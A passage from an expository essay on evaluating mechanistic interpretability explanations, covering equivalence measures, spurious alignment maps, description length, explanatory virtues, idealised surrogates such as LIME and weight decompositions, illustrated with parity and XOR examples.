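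In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) planted whole algorithms instead. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Like Tracr, their procedure turns a program into a transformer. They then made 100 variants of each transformer, with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm.

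They used these networks to test a measure called congruity, which estimates whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. The method makes a variant of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether each variant's activations resemble those of its own original more than those of the other network. Two sets of activations are similar if a linear map can turn each into the other with little error. Congruity is 0 if the variants always resemble their own originals more closely, and 1 if they do so only half the time, since the comparison then can't distinguish the two networks.

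Congruity was high between networks with the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. In this test, the measure therefore separates different algorithms well and also reflects similarities between ways of sorting.

### Wider classes and new tests

A researcher who finds nothing with a narrow class can widen it a little at a time. If the score hardly changes, the result probably doesn't depend on the exact limits of the class. *Refit the Probe* repeated one of its analyses with a hidden layer added to the linear probe. In one transformer layer, the linear probe scored 0.961 and the larger probe scored 0.969. In the same layer of a model trained on a different objective, the linear probe scored 0.560 and the larger probe scored 0.525, so the low score was not due to the probe being linear.

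A large improvement is harder to interpret. Sutter and colleagues found a match for the carry variable only when they went beyond rotations. That result alone could mean that Llama stores the carry in a form that rotations miss. Only the further tests suggested that the match was false.

Testing on new inputs catches some false matches. The non-linear maps for indirect object identification failed on unfamiliar names. But a parasite feature can pass this check. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues gave Llama sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and asked for the overall sentiment. They trained a map so that swapping a food for a form of entertainment would push the answer towards "positive", and the reverse swap towards "negative". On nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, the swaps still made the intended answer about 37 times as likely relative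 to the other, although the topic of a sentence shouldn't determine its sentiment. New words don't expose the problem because any food or form of entertainment falls on the expected side of the separating direction.

Removing the dimensions, moving activations around the plane and training for changes other than 10 revealed more, because these new interventions tested the network in ways the original swaps did not. None of these tests is automatic, because a researcher has to work out how a true carry variable would behave differently from a false one.

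### When rival explanations agree

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it predicts what a network will do or lets people control it. The parasite features show that one must say whether the goal is prediction or control. The map for the gender rule lets people control the verb, but the rule itself wrongly predicts the verb in every ordinary sentence about a woman.

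Two explanations can also both be true because they describe different levels. For example, a network that runs the two-state parity automaton checks whether the number of ones is odd, and it does so by flipping a bit at every 1. Different levels don't account for most of the 45,000 explanations of the XOR network, though, since Méloux and colleagues held the level and purpose of the explanation fixed. They also mention that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so a unique explanation may be too much to ask for.

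Sun and Toneva call two explanations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Two formulas that fit the same XOR network may therefore not be equivalent, because another network might fit only one of them.

Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm again depends on which alignment maps are allowed. If every map is allowed and the conditions of the theorem about unrestricted maps hold, all algorithms for a task are equivalent. If an explanation must instead keep every detail of a circuit, each setting of the weights needs its own explanation. Sun and Toneva conclude that equivalence makes sense only relative to a chosen level of detail.

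Sun and Toneva also applied congruity to language models that perform indirect object identification. Earlier studies had found one circuit in two GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These results agree with the earlier studies but aren't fully independent of them, because Sun and Toneva made their variants by changing components that those studies had judged unimportant. If the measure proves reliable, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one in the same family.

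Some differences between two descriptions of a network are harmless. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider explanations in which each concept corresponds to a block of coordinates. They prove that two kinds of change preserve every such explanation: re-expressing the coordinates within a block in any invertible way, and rearranging the coordinates while keeping track of which block each belongs to. Any change that isn't a combination of these breaks at least one explanation.

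Their example of a harmful change again uses XOR. Suppose two concepts correspond to the bits *x₁* and *x₂*, and we replace them with *y₁* = *x₁* XOR *x₂* and *y₂* = *x₂*. No information is lost, but *x₁* now depends on both new bits, so it no longer has a block of its own. Setting *x₁* to 0 now means copying *y₂* into *y₁* instead of setting *y₁* to a fixed value.

By this theorem, the stable unit for an intervention is a whole block. For example, two autoencoders might represent the circle of weekdays in the same plane but with different axes. Once we translate between the axes, setting both coordinates picks out the same day in both autoencoders, but setting only one can have different effects. In a small experiment on artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred whole-block interventions between separately trained autoencoders with approximately the same effects.

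The map behind the gender rule is a harmful change in this sense because it replaces *v* with *v* − 4*g*, which mixes the direction for verbs with the neuron for gender. We could reject it if we already knew that gender and verb number were separate blocks. For the carry in Llama's additions, however, the researchers were trying to find the correct blocks, and the theorem assumes they are already known.

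## Why restricting the class adds explanatory weight

An exact decision tree for ten-bit parity needs 1,024 leaves, while an exact automaton needs two states. Both compute the same function, so the size of an explanation depends on the class of models allowed as well as on the network.

| Class | What a good fit would rule out | What the form cannot express | Result for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
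| Linear model near one input | networks that respond differently to the tested changes | effects that depend on another feature | equal weights; 83% of variance explained in a narrow neighbourhood, 7% in a wider one |
| Small decision tree | networks whose output depends on many features at once | sums, except as staircases | 1,024 leaves |
| Finite automaton | networks that need unlimited memory | nesting of unlimited depth | two states |
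| Symbolic formula | functions with no short formula in the chosen operators | whatever needs a missing operator | one line, given a remainder operator |
| RASP program | methods that work only at particular lengths | depends on the dialect | impossible in C-RASP; three lines in D-RASP, with an arbitrary function in one of them |
| Sparse feature circuit | networks that need most of their features for the task | whatever ends up in the error terms | 512 features, if they read the bits directly |
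| Transformer Program | nothing about any other network | anything beyond its tables and simple attention | one counting head and a table of 11 entries (untested) |
| Algorithm with a linear alignment map | networks that don't keep the algorithm's variables linearly separate | variables stored non-linearly | on four bits, the pairwise algorithm fits a hand-built network and the left-to-right one doesn't |

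A class that contains every lookup table excludes no function, because some table fits each one. A match with a narrower class could be worth more because it rules out alternatives, or because the matching model compresses the function, is understandable to people, resembles the network's architecture, or predicts what the network will do in new cases.

### Ruling out alternatives

There are few short descriptions, so few functions can have one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) shows that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have a description of *k* bits or fewer. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions from ten bits to one bit. At most one in 2⁹⁵² of them has a description of 72 bits or fewer, so a random function would almost never have one.

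But a trained network isn't a random function. If we already know that it computes the parity of some subset of the bits, only 1,024 functions are plausible, and learning that it uses all ten bits rules out just the other 1,023. The value of a match therefore depends on which functions were already plausible too, as the results on informative gradients showed.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues extracted a three-line program for finding the most frequent letter. The program's match to the network could have failed, because few programs that short would have fitted.

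Restricting the class does not always leave a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues searched an XOR network for explanations that used only subnetworks and logic gates, and more than 45,000 fitted perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of such ambiguity. In underspecification, the observations are too weak to separate the candidates, and restricting the class is the main remedy. In overdetermination, several mechanisms inside the network are each sufficient for the behaviour, and researchers need more targeted interventions to separate them. Restricting the algorithms also achieves little if the alignment maps are unrestricted, because almost any algorithm for the task then fits.

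### Compression

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, prefers the model that allows the shortest complete description of the data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives its two-part form:

$$L(D;M) = L(M) + L(D\mid M)$$

Here *L(M)* is the number of bits needed to describe the model *M*, and *L(D | M)* is the number needed to describe the data *D* to someone who already has the model. Gauderis and colleagues apply this to interpretability by treating the network's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the model. *L(D | M)* is then the number of bits needed to correct the explanation's errors.

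A lookup table for ten-bit parity takes 1,024 bits, one for each string, if the strings come in an agreed order. The Python expression `sum(x)%2` has nine characters, including a line break to mark its end, which is 72 bits at eight bits per character. If an explanation gets *e* strings wrong, we correct it by stating *e*, which takes about 10 bits, and then identifying those strings, which takes log₂ of the number of ways to choose *e* strings from 1,024.

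| Explanation | Explanation, in bits | Corrections, in bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| Best tree with 15 single-bit tests | at least 50 | 1,029 | at least 1,079 |
| `sum(x)%2` | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| `sum(x)%2`, for a network that gets three strings wrong | 72 | 37 | 109 |

Specifying which input bit each of the tree's tests uses takes about 50 bits. The tree is wrong on 508 strings, so a description of the network that uses the tree is longer than a list of the network's outputs. The short program remains a good explanation even when the network makes a few mistakes.

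Counting bits also captures complexity that other measures of size leave out. The D-RASP program for parity has only three lines, but if its arbitrary function were written as a list of answers, that list alone would take 11,476 bits.

### The choice of language

The program's length of 72 bits depends on the choice of Python. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* points out that a class of models can serve as a description language, with models outside the class having infinite length. If the class has *N* members, each can be described in log₂ *N* bits. There are 1,024 parities of subsets of ten bits, so a language built for these functions can describe our parity in only 10 bits. A language with a single symbol for ten-bit parity could make the description even shorter.

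We can shorten the description of any function by building it into the language, even if it seems a less reasonable addition than parity. Suppose we choose a function's 1,024 outputs by tossing a coin. We can define a language in which the bit 0 stands for this function, and the bit 1 followed by a Python program means whatever that program means. The random function now takes 1 bit to describe, and parity takes 73. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, make the general point that any probability distribution amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language.

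The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Let *K*_A(*x*) be the length of the shortest program in language A that outputs *x*. For any two languages A and B that can express every computation, there is a constant *c* such that

$$K_A(x) \le K_B(x) + c \quad\text{for every } x$$

To prove this, we write an interpreter for B in A and put it in front of the shortest B program for *x*. The constant is the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on *x*.

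The theorem holds for the language with the random function, but it doesn't prevent the reversal. A Python interpreter for that language has to contain the random outputs, so the constant is almost certainly about a thousand bits or more. The theorem guarantees the same order in both languages only for functions whose lengths differ by more than the sum of the constants in both directions. Every ten-bit function has a Python program not much longer than 1,024 bits, so with constants this large we can learn almost nothing from the theorem about which ten-bit function is simpler.

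The constant matters less with longer inputs. A lookup table for thirty-bit strings has over a billion bits, while `sum(x)%2` still has 72, so an interpreter of a few thousand bits can't change which is shorter. But explanations that people can read are short, and the difference in length between two of them may easily be smaller than the constant.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring length from an "information vantage point", which is everything one already has access to. For someone who knows where to find a copy of *Hamlet*, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to identify the whole play. By this standard, a parity operation is a fair addition to the language for readers who know about odd and even numbers, but a symbol for a thousand coin tosses is not. This makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but it makes the length of an explanation depend on the reader.

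### Simplicity and being hard to vary

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats simplicity as one of several explanatory virtues, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It draws these virtues from four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science and treats three as most important: simplicity, being hard to vary, and fruitfulness, which is success on data that weren't available when someone devised the explanation.

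Their framework separates three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in an explanation, conciseness is its description length given a background theory, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. An explanation can be simple by one measure but not by another. For example, each error term in a sparse feature circuit counts as one entity but can take many bits to describe.

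An explanation is hard to vary if nobody can easily adjust it to fit data that contradict it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as being at a local maximum of

$$hv(E)=\log \mathrm{Acc}(E)-k(E)$$

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that the explanation *E* assigns to the observed data, and *k(E)* is its complexity. If we measure both terms in bits, this is the two-part description length with its sign reversed. An explanation is therefore hard to vary when no small edit shortens the total.

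The parity program passes this test for obvious edits. Changing its 2 to a 3, for example, leaves it correct on only 341 of the 1,024 strings, and correcting the rest takes more than 900 bits. The lookup table is much easier to vary. Deleting a row shortens the table by one bit, but specifying the missing output takes one bit, so the total stays the same.

The framework also explains what is wrong with the complete trace of a network's calculations, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the straightforward explanation. This trace is accurate, precise and falsifiable, but it isn't simple and treats every input separately. It is also easy to vary, since slightly changing a single weight usually makes no difference to performance.

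Sparse autoencoders have a milder form of this last problem, because features with little effect on the output act as free parameters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mainly criticize circuit researchers for studying circuits one at a time and rarely asking how circuits for related tasks fit together. They think compact proofs are promising. This method turns an explanation into a proof of a lower bound on the network's accuracy, so a better explanation gives a higher bound or a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models this way.

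Whether simpler explanations of neural networks are more likely to be true is partly an empirical question, and van Rossem and Saxe's parity network gives evidence on both sides. It became possible to describe the network more compactly just as it learned to handle longer strings, but the simplest equivalent automaton, which has two states, still misdescribed the network's internal states.

### Explanations people can follow

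*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting parts. An explanation beyond that limit may be correct without helping anyone understand the network. Readable parts also let people modify a model, as in SHIFT, where they judged which features to delete from a biased classifier.

Shorter explanations aren't always easier to follow. Gauderis and colleagues split the complexity of an explanation into two parts. The first is the length of the description of the network's components and connections, which doesn't depend on the reader. The second is the difficulty of relating those components to ideas the reader already has. Replacing several linear components with one non-linear component might shorten the description but make it harder to relate to those ideas. A compression improves the explanation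 only if it reduces the first part by more than it increases the second.

Readability also doesn't make an explanation true. The two one-test trees for the diagonal boundary were equally readable, and both were wrong about which features mattered.

### Can a false model explain?

Rudin argued that if people still need a black box once they have an explanation of it, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, turns this kind of criticism into an argument with three premises: that a surrogate computes a different function from the network, that it doesn't match the network's outputs perfectly, and that a model with both faults probably doesn't give much understanding. He accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because good scientific models often have both faults.

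His example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another. No real molecules are like that, and a more accurate equation exists, but students still learn something about gases from the simpler law. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise points out that science has not historically required strict truth.

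Fleisher calls a useful misrepresentation of this kind an idealisation and describes three benefits. It can make a model simple enough to understand. It can show that some factors don't matter, as the gas law does by setting the attraction between molecules to zero. It can also set aside factors that do matter so that one pattern stands out. For instance, a model of food-sharing among vampire bats assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, to isolate the long-term rewards of returning favours.

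He argues that LIME has all three benefits. It replaces a complicated function with a short weighted sum, gives unimportant features a weight of zero, and concentrates on small changes to the input, which are often the ones a loan applicant can make.

Parity shows how this defence can fail. When LIME has to drop five of the ten bits, it gives them zero weight, which wrongly marks them as irrelevant and doesn't reveal any pattern. Fleisher allows for such cases. He treats his three benefits as only defeasible evidence of a good idealisation, and he also requires the model to fit and predict well.

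Another advantage of the gas law over many surrogates is that physicists know roughly when it stops working. Fleisher concedes that different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction and that adversaries can manipulate some of them, so many current explanations may not be well supported. His argument shows that falsehood alone is not enough reason to reject a surrogate, but not that any particular surrogate is reliable. For that, someone has to establish where the surrogate holds, as with the limits on an explanation card.

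One could also reply that all our understanding comes from the true parts of an idealised model, and that the false parts only make it convenient. On this view, we learn from the linear fit to parity that every bit matters equally near one string. The linear form makes this easy to read, but we learn nothing true from it about how the network works.

### Matching the architecture

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations should be built from the same kind of parts as the network. Transcoders have a different form from the layers they replace, so it is hard to relate the explanation to the network's weights, predict the effects of editing those weights, or know whether the explanation will hold for other kinds of input.

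Bushnaq and colleagues' own method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each the product of one column and one row. It looks for a sum in which only a few of these components matter for any given input. They applied it to a language model with 67 million parameters and changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing one component by hand. This supports their argument, since the edit acted directly on the weights they had interpreted.

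A counterexample shows that a decomposition can match a network's architecture without explaining the network. Suppose we invent, for each training input, a separate component that produces the right output on its own, and then add one more component so that the total equals the network's real weights. This decomposition has the network's own form and reproduces each training output with a single component, but it is just a lookup table. We could construct the components for the individual inputs without looking inside the network.

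To exclude such tables, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the output stay the same whichever of the supposedly irrelevant components are removed. If one set of components explains the network's behaviour on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together must still reproduce the network's output on both inputs. The invented components would fail this test because they were designed to work alone.

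Their real decomposition passes only partly. They used an optimiser to search for harmful combinations and measured the change in the model's output probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The divergence was 0.83 after about 20 steps but 40.2 after 320. They don't yet know how much robustness an explanation needs, since a strict enough test might also reject explanations that are accurate for all practical purposes.

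A class of models whose form differs from the network's can still reveal something important. LIME, which doesn't use anything inside the classifier it explains, found that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting". Matching the architecture matters more when researchers want to explain or edit the mechanism.

### Predicting new inputs and interventions

Without some restriction on the class of models, observations don't support any prediction about new inputs. Suppose we have seen a network's output on 1,000 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings. Then 2²⁴ functions agree with these observations, and half of them output 1 on any particular unseen string. Ebtekar and colleagues use this kind of count to show that every useful prediction depends on an assumption that the data can't supply.

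A small class supplies such an assumption, but the assumption may be wrong. In an example from Ebtekar and colleagues, an unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, with arithmetic modulo 19. We know that it maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. The class of functions *ax + b* and the class of functions *x³ − 4x² + ax + b* each have 361 members, and only one member of each class fits these values. The one from the first class maps 0 to 0, while the one from the second maps 0 to 9.

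The second class seems contrived because Ebtekar and colleagues chose the terms *x³ − 4x²* after seeing the three data points. Fixing the class before the search prevents this tailoring. But an honestly chosen class can still be wrong, so researchers have to test its predictions.

The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for nested brackets passed a demanding test of this kind by predicting the full model's mistakes on long lists.

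An explanation can succeed on new cases and still misdescribe the network. The dark-matter formula that Cranmer and colleagues found did better than the network on new cases, which was evidence against it as a description of the network. The false match for sentiment in Llama also worked on new words. A correct prediction is good evidence for an explanation when it is about the network itself and rival explanations predict something else.

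### Truth and use

We can separate reasons to believe an explanation from reasons to use it by asking what would change if someone else read it. Its predictions about an intervention would be just as accurate, and it would rule out the same alternatives, given the same background knowledge about the network. Both properties therefore bear on whether the explanation is true. The new reader might find it much harder or easier to follow, so readability is a reason to use it.

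A short description in a language fixed beforehand is evidence of a real regularity in the network's behaviour, because few functions have such a short description. But if we choose the language to suit the reader, the description is short partly because it relies on what the reader already knows. Choosing models that match the network's architecture indirectly helps us judge whether an explanation is true, because it makes the explanation easier to check against the weights.

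Readability would also be evidence of truth if successful networks tended to work in ways people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture something like this for the most important behaviour of systems with implicit explanatory knowledge, and call it the weak principle of explanatory optimism. Gauderis and colleagues use it to motivate searching for compact descriptions, but their formal results don't assume it. If a network has no simpler interpretation, they expect the search for one to fail.

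That failure is informative only if people can see it. Large error terms in a feature circuit show it, as does a low fit score for a linear model. If the important bits are listed without that score, readers can't tell that the linear model fits poorly.
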